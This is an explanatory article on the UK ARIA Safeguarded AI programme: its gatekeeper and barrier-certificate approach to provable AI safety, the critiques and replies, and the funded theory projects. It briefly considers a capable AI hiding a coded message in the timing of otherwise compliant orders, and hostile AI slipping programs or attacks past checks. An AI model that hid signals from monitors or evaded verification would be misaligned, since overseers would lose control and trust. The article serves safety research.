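# The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and public funding for mathematical AI safety research

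## What the programme is and why its funding of theory drew attention

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. Since 2024 the programme has funded mathematics and software for proving that systems built or run by artificial intelligence stay within stated limits. Its first call for proposals went out to theorists, when much AI safety work consisted of testing existing models.

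ARIA puts a director in charge of each programme and gives them wide freedom over how to spend its money. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes appointments that typically last three years, with a possible two-year extension, modelled on those at ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Directors set technical goals, drop projects that are not working and put more money into those that are. A programme is supposed to pursue work that probably would not happen without ARIA.

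David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", was the first director of Safeguarded AI. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", under which an AI system may act only within limits that a checked proof supports. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped that a success would persuade scientists and governments that the approach was a workable route to advanced AI. ARIA's launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), compared the intended level of assurance to that of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

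The aims are different now. Nora Ammann, the current director, starts from the observation that AI agents write software far faster than anyone can check it. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, of May 2026, describes an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents would produce software and designs that carry proofs, with cybersecurity as the initial use. Ammann also reports that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now puts its effort into making society's systems harder to break. A statement about what Safeguarded AI is for therefore needs a date:

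- February 2024: Dalrymple published the first version of the thesis.
- April 2024: ARIA launched the programme and opened a £3.5 million call for theory.
- Mid-2024: work began. The theory strand, which ARIA labels Technical Area 1.1, came to include 22 projects.
- April 2025: nine teams were taking up possible applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).
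- 28 November 2025: in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency explained why it had abandoned an £18 million plan to train specialised AI and would expand the toolkit instead.
- Spring 2026: Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser.
- May 2026: Ammann published the new thesis, and ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects.
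- October 2026: ARIA presented eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million, in an article that ARIA's *All Insights* lists under the 29th.
- End of 2027: the programme is due to finish.

### What a proof covers that testing does not

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, a precise statement of how the system may behave. In file compression, for example, one program shrinks a file by describing its repetitions briefly, and a second program restores it. The obvious specification is that compressing and then restoring any file gives back exactly the original.

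Suppose the compressor just counts repeats, so that AAAAB becomes 4A1B. A tester might try a thousand files and find that each comes back intact, but nearly all possible files would still be untested. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different files of only ten bytes (256¹⁰), and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years.

A proof instead starts with the empty file, which clearly comes back intact. It then considers any other file and assumes that every shorter file comes back intact. The file begins with a run of k identical bytes, followed by a remainder, r, which may be empty. The compressor writes k, the byte, and the compressed form of r. The restoring program writes the byte k times and then restores r, which comes back intact because it is shorter than the whole file. So the whole file comes back intact. The result for files of length one follows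 from the empty file, the result for length two follows from those shorter files, and so on for every length. The argument uses only one property of the file, that it starts with a run, which is true of every file that is not empty.

Trying to write the proof also exposes a bug that a tester could easily miss. If the programmer stores each count in a single byte, the largest count is 255, so the count for a run of 256 identical bytes wraps round to zero and the run vanishes from the restored file. A thousand ordinary letters and reports may not contain one such run. But anyone attempting the proof gets stuck at the step where the restoring program "reads k", and has to either split long runs or restrict the claim to files without them.

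A tired reader checking a proof on paper can miss a bad step. Formal verification guards against this with a proof checker, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as a small, trusted program that confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker's verdict is equally reliable whether a person or an AI system found the proof, and however they found it, so the method appeals to people who want to use AI without having to trust it.

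The compression example exists at full scale. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof language Lean, worked with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on a verified version of zlib, a compression library used on almost every computer. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work took roughly 660 sessions with the agent. The central theorem covers every input under one gigabyte. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, stressed that the AI had no special training in theorem proving and wrote in *Lean* (2026) that the result "was not expected to be possible yet".

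The theorem does not require the compressed file to be any smaller than the original, so a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor itself produced, so on its own it gives no assurance about a malformed file that an attacker has built to crash the restoring program. Somebody has to think of each such requirement, write it down and prove it separately. ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the assumptions underneath a proof may fail in use. It also excludes attacks that do not go through the code, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a badly configured machine. ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack whatever the funded teams had verified.

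The technique was rare for decades because it was expensive. According to the same call, seL4, a small operating-system core and one of the best-known verified programs, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has changed this quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's Claude models had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs there that had gone unnoticed for years.

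Proving something about an AI system that acts in the world is harder than any of this. Dalrymple argued for trying because testing is weak. An "eval" uses a finite set of questions to estimate how often a model's answers are unsafe. Any problem it finds is real, but even if it finds none, users may still find prompts outside the set that produce one. Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions, much as the compression theorem holds across all files. That theorem concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, but proving that the grid will not black out requires a mathematical description of the grid, which ARIA calls a world model, and the proof is only as good as that description.

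### Theoretical and empirical safety research

AI safety research falls roughly into two kinds. Theoretical research mainly produces definitions, theorems and arguments, while empirical research mainly produces measurements of AI models or experiments on them.

Vanessa Kosoy's project in the theory strand is plainly theoretical. Its goals include "regret bounds" for learners that start with only a partial description of the world, according to ARIA's list of the strand's projects, *Safeguarded AI*. Regret is how much worse a learner did than it would have done by following the best available strategy from the start, and a regret bound is an upper limit on that difference. Kosoy can prove such a bound with pen and paper, and it remains valid when new AI models are released.

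The nonprofit METR does empirical work, giving AI models tasks of different lengths and recording how long a task each model can complete. Every new model makes the results out of date, and METR collects them to track that change. The measurements also affected ARIA's theorists. In November 2025, Dalrymple cited them as evidence that AI was advancing faster than the programme's plan had assumed.

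Some projects combine theory and experiment. The machine-learning strand, which ARIA cancelled that month, was meant to train a neural network to control a complex system in simulation, with a provable limit on the probability of harm and better performance than controllers without such a limit. This required both a theorem and an experimental comparison, and it is hard to say which would have been the main product. Estimates of what funders spend on theory therefore depend on how such projects are classified.

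Theory is itself divided, and this division matters more for comparing funders. Researchers in formal methods, learning theory and agent foundations all rely on proofs, but they ask different questions about the same system. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid. A researcher in formal methods, which includes formal verification, takes the controller and a model of the grid as given and tries to prove that the probability of a blackout stays below some figure. A learning theorist asks what performance can be guaranteed once the system has learned from a certain amount of data, and how many serious mistakes it may make while learning. Someone working on agent foundations asks what it would mean for the system to have a goal, how it should reason about a world that contains the system itself, and whether it would keep its goal if it could rewrite its own code. Researchers in agent foundations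 are trying to understand advanced AI before it exists, so they often have no particular system to examine.

Most of ARIA's 22 theory projects belong to formal methods or to the mathematics underneath them, especially category theory, which studies how structures combine. Kosoy's project is the clearest exception. It uses tools from learning theory and, like agent foundations, is concerned with systems that may match or surpass human intelligence. Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex leads another project that doesn't fit neatly into formal methods, on how to analyse and improve AI systems' world models. ARIA now lists Kosoy's project as closed and Rosas's as active. A funder can evidently spend a lot on theory but very little on agent foundations, and a single total for "theory" would not show this.

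### The funders and the question between them

When the programme began, according to Dalrymple, very little research money went to quantitative safety guarantees, even by the standards of AI safety, because most people thought them impossible or impractical. ARIA, a government agency, then committed £59 million to the idea. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) covered the launch. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, later joined as scientific director, as ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* announced. The theory funding drew a lot of attention for its size, since the £3.5 million in the first call was about 6% of the programme's budget. ARIA funded theory first because the rest of the original plan depended on it. The software developers needed a mathematical language to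 implement, and the application builders needed the software.

ARIA, government AI safety institutes and private foundations have all paid for research of this sort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models and gives grants to outside researchers. Its Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per grant in fields from computer science to cognitive science, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Dalrymple saw the two public bodies as having different roles, with AISI doing technical work that feeds directly into policy and ARIA paying for fundamental research that might open new options in three to ten years. Private foundations were supporting AI safety research before either public body existed.

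ARIA's rule that a programme should attempt what would otherwise probably not happen raises the question of whether public money restored support for theory that those foundations had reduced. Answering it requires evidence from the foundations' grants that they did reduce their support. The answer also depends on the kind of theory, since a new grant in category theory is of little use to someone who has lost support for work on agent foundations. ARIA's funding has an end date, so the answer partly depends on whether anyone else will pay these researchers after 2027.

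## How a mathematical safety guarantee is supposed to work

The gatekeeper in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis sits between an AI system and whatever the system controls, and lets an output through only with a checked proof. A few months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a wider family of designs called "guaranteed safe AI". Each combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier establishes how far the AI system meets the specification within the world model.

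The paper cites the history of bridges as a reason to try. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### The steps of the gatekeeper workflow

Suppose a hospital pharmacy keeps 20 units of an emergency medicine and wants an AI system to take over ordering it. The pharmacists worry most about running out.

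They begin with a world model, in this case a mathematical description of how orders, deliveries and demand change the stock. In Dalrymple's plan, AI models trained for the purpose would draft such descriptions from scientific papers, data and conversations with experts. The experts would review every change, much as programmers review code, with all earlier versions kept. Dalrymple wanted the drafting models to be at most about as capable as a person, although the AI system that finally took control could be far more capable.

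Next, people agree on a specification. Dalrymple imagined deliberation among everyone with a stake in the outcome. They might, for example, require a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Checking this means running the world model twice under the same circumstances, once with the AI's actions and once without, and counting only the harms that occur in the first run but not the second. The pharmacists ask for a simpler specification, a chance below 0.1% that the stock ever reaches zero.

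An AI system then proposes a certificate and a controller, which is the program that will place the orders. The certificate may be very hard to find, but the proof checker can test it easily. If the certificate fails, the AI system receives a counterexample or an error message and tries again. If it passes, people still have to decide whether the benefits of using the controller outweigh the remaining risk.

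Once the controller is running, a monitor compares events with the world model. If medicine starts leaving the shelf faster than the model allows, the proof no longer applies and a backup takes control. Switching the system off may not be safe, since a self-driving car in traffic, for example, still has to get to the side of the road. In the "black-box simplex architecture", one design that Dalrymple cited, the verifier must show before every action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot show this in time, the backup takes over immediately, and the check made one step earlier has already shown that the backup can recover.

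### How strong each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
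| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Test templates with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
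| 5 | None needed: the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time |
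| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee from the verifier. The grades do not measure how feasible a method is. A level 5 world model requires the guarantee to hold in every possible world, and no ordering policy can keep the pharmacy stocked in all of them, because in some a thief empties the shelf. A high grade in one column also cannot make up for a low one in another, since a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only what will happen in the simulator.

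The paper's formal definition has four parts. A policy, π, chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model, m, gives the possible probabilities of what happens next for every state and action. A specification, ψ, assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier computes or estimates that number, ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the number falls within a permitted range. For the pharmacy, ψ is the probability of running out, and the permitted range is anything below 0.001. The formula's only connection to the real pharmacy is a separate requirement that the model cover every future effect relevant to safety, and the verifier cannot check whether the model meets it.

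### A limit on the chance of ever reaching danger

Level 9 asks for a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. One way to get it is to find a function V that gives every state of the system a number, a sort of danger score, and meets three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

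The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V's starting value. Mathematicians call a quantity that meets the third condition a supermartingale.

The proof uses a huge number of runs from the same starting state. Each run stops if it reaches an unsafe state, so its V no longer changes. By the third condition, the average of V over all the runs after n steps is at most V(start). Let Pₙ be the fraction of runs that have reached an unsafe state by step n. V is at least 1 for each of those runs and at least 0 for the rest, so the average is at least Pₙ. Therefore Pₙ ≤ V(start). Since n can be any number, this bound holds however long the system runs.

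This is a case of Ville's inequality: the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level c is at most its expected starting value divided by c (*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, 2024). Here c is 1. Engineers call V a barrier certificate, and they use such certificates because computing the exact probability for a large system takes too long (*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate*, 2025).

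Suppose that with the proposed controller, according to the pharmacists' world model, the stock rises by one unit with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4 at each step. The AI system offers the certificate V(k) = (2/3)ᵏ, where k is the number of units in stock. This is never negative, and at zero units it equals 1. For the third condition, the checker works out the expected value after one step:

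0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ = (2/3)ᵏ × (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2) = (2/3)ᵏ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ᵏ

The expected value stays the same, so the certificate is valid. With 20 units at the start, the chance of ever running out is at most (2/3)²⁰, which is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. That is within the pharmacists' limit of 0.1%. This one calculation covers every possible stock level and an unlimited period. A thousand simulated runs would probably contain no shortage, so the pharmacists could not use them to tell a risk of 0.03% from a risk of zero.

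The AI system cannot get a better result by overstating safety. If it proposed V(k) = (1/2)ᵏ, which would put the risk at one in a million, the bracket would come to 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The checker would reject this V because it rises by 10% per step on average. A certificate can also be valid but too weak to be useful. For V(k) = (4/5)ᵏ, the bracket comes to 0.98, which is allowed, but the resulting limit on the risk is 1.2%.

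In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) interpreted advocates of the approach as promising failure rates of zero, and thought they could deliver only rough estimates at best. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called this a false choice. The pharmacy example supports Ammann, since its 0.03% is neither zero nor an estimate. But the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows estimates that become reliable only as computing time grows without limit, which is weaker than what a pharmacist would expect from the word "guarantee".

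### The model may not match the world

If demand is a little higher than the pharmacists thought, and the true probability of a rise is 0.55, the risk of running out becomes (0.45/0.55)²⁰, or about 1.8%. That is sixty times the limit they proved. The proof was valid, but the figure of 0.6 was wrong. The checker could not detect this because it compares a certificate with the model, not with the pharmacy. If the true probability were 0.5 or lower, the stock would be certain to run out eventually.

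Dickson's main objection is of this kind. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that the program would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of that risk. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality.

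Ammann replied that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. The pharmacists could state only that the probability of a rise is at least 0.55. The certificate (9/11)ᵏ gives a limit of 1.8%, which holds for every probability in that range. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be both sound and informative.

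Who is right depends on how low the probability of a rise might be. To meet Dalrymple's illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy needs 23 units if the probability is 0.6, 46 if it is only known to be at least 0.55, and 231 if it might be as low as 0.51. If it might be 0.5, no stock is large enough. Records would help to narrow the range, but even if the true figure is 0.6, the pharmacists would need to observe roughly 1,300 steps before they could be 99.99% confident that it is above 0.55, and next winter may differ from the recorded past. Ammann's reply therefore works for a pharmacy with good records and steady demand, which needs only a moderate stock. For a system whose behaviour nobody can narrow down, the proof would still be correct, but the upper limit it gives on the probability of failure would be close to 100%.

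Dalrymple and colleagues add that the calculation can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs a model that is almost never wrong, and the formula does not show how to find ε.

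The backup is a better answer to the pharmacy's problem. Suppose an emergency order always arrives within five steps and the stock never falls by more than one unit per step. The AI system may take any action while there are at least seven units. If the stock drops to six, the backup places the emergency order, and at least one unit will be left when the delivery arrives. The stock therefore never reaches zero, and the error in the 0.6 figure does not matter because the proof does not use it. The proof relies on two simpler assumptions that a monitor can check. A late delivery, or two units leaving in one step, would show that one of them has failed.

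Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems wrong to me as a criticism of the design, because the proof depends on a condition that the monitor checks.

This criticism is fairer when applied to the word "guarantee". The backup also has to exist. An emergency delivery can restock a pharmacy that is running low, but a pathogen can't be recalled after its release.

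*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a system that would verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson objected that to predict a new virus's effects, the model would have to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit of what researchers could do. Ammann answered that a cautious test needs far less. It could reject every sequence for a virus that might have a protein allowing it to enter a human cell, although this would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

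That would be a large saving, but the test covers only infection, and Dickson had also mentioned harmful DNA that somebody inserts directly into a cell. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, proposed instead that a safety board list the permitted sequences and that the synthesis machine be provably unable to make any others. This is much more achievable, because the proof would be about a machine rather than about biology. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and no proof would cover that judgement.

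Dickson raised a related objection, asking how a buyer could know that the physical device matches the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These are reasonable suggestions, but in the 2026 thesis Ammann still lists the problem among those that need further research.

Ammann also argues more generally that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This answers Hatfield-Dodds well when the assumptions are easier to check than the AI system. A pharmacist, for example, can compare the figure of 0.6 with the delivery records, but can learn very little by inspecting a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about chess, whose rules are much simpler than any policy for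 playing it well.

They also argue that any AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system could have an accurate model in a form that no person can audit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a current line of work in which agents would learn their models from experience and measure how far each simplified model departs from the original. That could replace some guesses about ε with measurements, although an error measured under past conditions may grow when conditions change.

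### Harm may resist specification

The pharmacists asked only that the stock never reach zero, so a controller could comply by never dispensing the medicine. Dalrymple's illustrative specification has the same gap. It forbids the AI from harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, so an AI that does nothing always meets it. The usual remedy is to add a second requirement that the system do its job. Both Dalrymple and Ammann intended to include one, but someone has to notice when it is missing.

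*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a more careful definition of harm, based on causal models. An action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than a default level and another available action would have left them better off. Suppose a power grid is about to fail, and an AI controller saves it by cutting off one street when it could have cut off another. If the default is having electricity, the controller has harmed the people on the street it cut off. It has not harmed them by the test in Dalrymple's thesis, because they would have lost power anyway had it done nothing. Both definitions are precise, and a verifier could work with either. Choosing between them is a moral and political decision, and the paper presents its version as only a starting point.

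Some harms have no workable definition. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people because it appears out of context. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms would need a rule for such cases and a model of everyone who might see the chatbot's answer.

Ammann answers this objection for engineered systems largely by narrowing the aim. The specification can name the states that a particular system must avoid, such as an empty shelf or an overloaded power line, or it can require only that the backup always be able to recover. It need not capture human values. AI tools can search for surprising cases that a draft specification permits. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, the kind of AI that most people use, because ordinary language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it.

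Research from 2026 suggests that specification is now the harder part, even where it is possible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications were usually well formed but often changed the meaning. A proof about a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance. The survey also found that monitoring during operation was the only method in demonstrated commercial use, and that its guarantees cover one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete the task safely.

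A very capable AI could also hide something harmful inside an output that meets the specification, such as a coded message in the exact timing of the pharmacy's orders. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI could choose only whether to answer. However, most practical problems have many acceptable solutions. The pharmacists could demand the cheapest schedule, with a fixed rule for ties, but proving that a schedule is the cheapest is usually much harder than proving that it is safe. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would meet such a condition, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

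### Proofs may not scale

Hatfield-Dodds argues that formally verifying large neural networks is intractable. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Computers also round the results of arithmetic, so a proof that treats the parameters as exact numbers may not apply to the program that runs.

Ammann largely agrees, and replies that guaranteed safe AI does not try to prove anything about large models. The large model can work in any way, as long as it produces a solution and a proof that the checker accepts. This is a good reply when the output is a plan or an ordinary program, but Dalrymple's thesis was more ambitious. It proposed turning a powerful AI model into a neural controller that people could verify directly. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts that an explicit proof for a neural network running a power grid may not be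 achievable, and puts more hope in certificates that are themselves neural networks.

The size of the system matters as well as the size of the network. A pharmacy with ten medicines, each with a hundred possible stock levels, has 10²⁰ possible states. With certificates, there is no need to check each state individually. If each medicine has its own valid certificate, their sum is a valid certificate for the whole pharmacy. If each of a thousand medicines has at most a 0.03% chance of ever running out, the sum guarantees only that the chance of any of them running out is at most 30%, which is too high to be useful. Raising the stock of each medicine from 20 units to 35 brings the total below 0.1%, because every extra unit cuts the risk for that medicine by a third.

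The addition works only if each medicine's figures hold whatever happens to the others. If all the deliveries come on one lorry, an urgent order for one medicine may delay the rest, and the separate certificates no longer apply. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove more generally that AI agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. Proofs about parts of a system therefore need explicit assumptions about how the parts affect one another.

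Recent theorems limit which programs can be verified as safe. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory, is true. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a similar limit, which no amount of computing power removes. Franco and Gershenson add that if an agent's memory and running time are bounded, its safety can be decided in principle, but the problem remains intractable in the worst case.

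The theorems do not rule out a gatekeeper, because it can reject any program that comes without a proof, including some safe ones, and so does not have to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle makes the same point, and shows that a checkable list can still include everything that must be allowed and exclude everything that must be refused, as long as the cases in between do not have to be decided. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problems came from programs designed to be difficult, not from typical ones. A hostile AI might well write such programs, but the gatekeeper would reject them. The practical drawback is losing the value of the safe programs that the gatekeeper also rejects.

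Dickson expected any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Engineers often use a weaker certificate, in which V may rise by a small amount, c, per step on average. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the limit for T steps as the starting value plus c × T. If c is one in a million, the limit grows by 0.1 percentage points every thousand steps. Ammann answers that people can approve a controller for a limited period and verify it again before the period ends. That should work wherever the system can stop safely if the new proof is not ready in time.

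Dickson also doubted that AI would make the work much easier before superintelligence arrived, when it would be too late. He expected AI to give some help with proofs but little with models and specifications. He was too cautious about proofs, as the verified compression library and Anthropic's proofs about open-source code show, but his forecast about models and specifications has held up better. Ammann now expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to examine carefully.

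### Which AI systems the guarantee would cover

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape and turned down an offer of co-authorship. In the comments under Ammann's reply, he complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the need for rigorous guarantees on advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important.

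Ammann acknowledges that the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. Within those fields, it is meant for AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover new physics by calculation alone. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, especially if they secured the software and infrastructure that a hostile AI or person would attack. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but does not regard it as an AI safety agenda. They disagree partly about where the danger lies, since protecting infrastructure limits the damage an uncontrolled AI can do without bringing the AI under control.

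Competition is another difficulty, because a company can use the same AI without a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also argues that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable, since a short loop of code that queries the tool for the next action and carries it out turns the tool into an agent. No theorem about certificates addresses either point. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that costs will fall as people reuse world models and specifications across AI systems, which is plausible for a power grid, where the physics stays the same when the controller changes.

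Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. ARIA had intended the cancelled machine-learning strand to provide such a demonstration.

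## The mathematics funded by the theory strand

A proof checker can compare a certificate with a world model only if both are written in a language it can read. ARIA asked the theory strand to define one such language for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. Its 2024 call for theory proposals describes the intended result as a single, dissertation-length reference document for software developers to implement.

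Real systems rarely fit one kind of model. A random walk describes the pharmacy's stock reasonably well, but an engineer would model the medicine refrigerator as a differential equation, the ordering software as a program, and an AI controller as a neural network. Specialists in each kind of model have their own tools and usually cannot carry a proof from one tool to another. The call named this fragmentation as part of the problem.

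ARIA also set out what the language should eventually handle. World models might be differential equations, Markov processes (in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one), games with several players, or programs that make random choices. Users should be able to join models of different kinds, state that one model is a simplified version of another, and check at least two kinds of certificate. The language should represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without hiding its structure. Changing one component of a model should require changing only a small part of the certificate. ARIA compared the goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind the database language SQL.

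No team had to deliver all of this. Each chose a problem that the language might depend on, with success criteria precise enough to be written, in principle, in a proof language such as Lean. ARIA planned to choose one project leader as lead author of the reference document for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026.

The table sorts the projects on ARIA's list by the main mathematical tool their titles suggest. Several would fit in more than one group.

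| Kind of mathematics | Project | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | Axiomatic Theories of String Diagrams | Fabio Zanasi, University College London |
| Category theory | Philosophical Applied Category Theory | David Corfield, independent |
| Category theory | Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK |
| Category theory | Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics | Filippo Bonchi, Pisa |
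| Category theory | Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Matteo Capucci, independent |
| Category theory | True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glasgow Lab for AI Verification |
| Category theory | String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic | Pawel Sobocinski, Tallinn |
| Category theory | Profunctors | Nicola Gambino, Manchester |
| Probabilistic programming and logic | Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI | Sam Staton, Oxford |
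| Probabilistic programming and logic | Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Robert Atkey, Strathclyde |
| Probabilistic programming and logic | Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, Kent |
| Certificates for stochastic systems | SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs | Alessandro Abate, Oxford |
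| Certificates for stochastic systems | Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham |
| Certificates for stochastic systems | ULTIMATE: Universal Stochastic Modelling, Verification and Synthesis Framework | Radu Calinescu, York |
| Concurrency | Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes | Nobuko Yoshida, Oxford |
| Concurrency | Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems | Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell |
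| Concurrency | Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets | Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn |
| Concurrency | Event Structures as World Models | Alex Kavvos, Bristol |
| Other | Safety: Core representation underlying safeguarded AI | Ohad Kammar, Edinburgh |
| Other | Learning-Theoretic AI Safety | Vanessa Kosoy, ALTER |
| Other | A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models | Fernando Rosas, Sussex |
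| Other | Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification | Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg |

Category theory studies how things combine while assuming as little as possible about the things themselves. Its string diagrams show boxes joined by wires, with exact rules for redrawing them. Probabilistic programming languages let a user describe random processes as programs and compute the probability of each result. Concurrency research studies systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages.

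Eight projects are mainly about category theory, and Staton's also uses it. ARIA invited this in its call. At least six of the eleven themes it suggested come from category theory, although it welcomed other approaches.

### Joining models of parts

Adding up separate certificates works only if the parts do not affect one another. When they do, engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced. Each part comes with an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it sends out.

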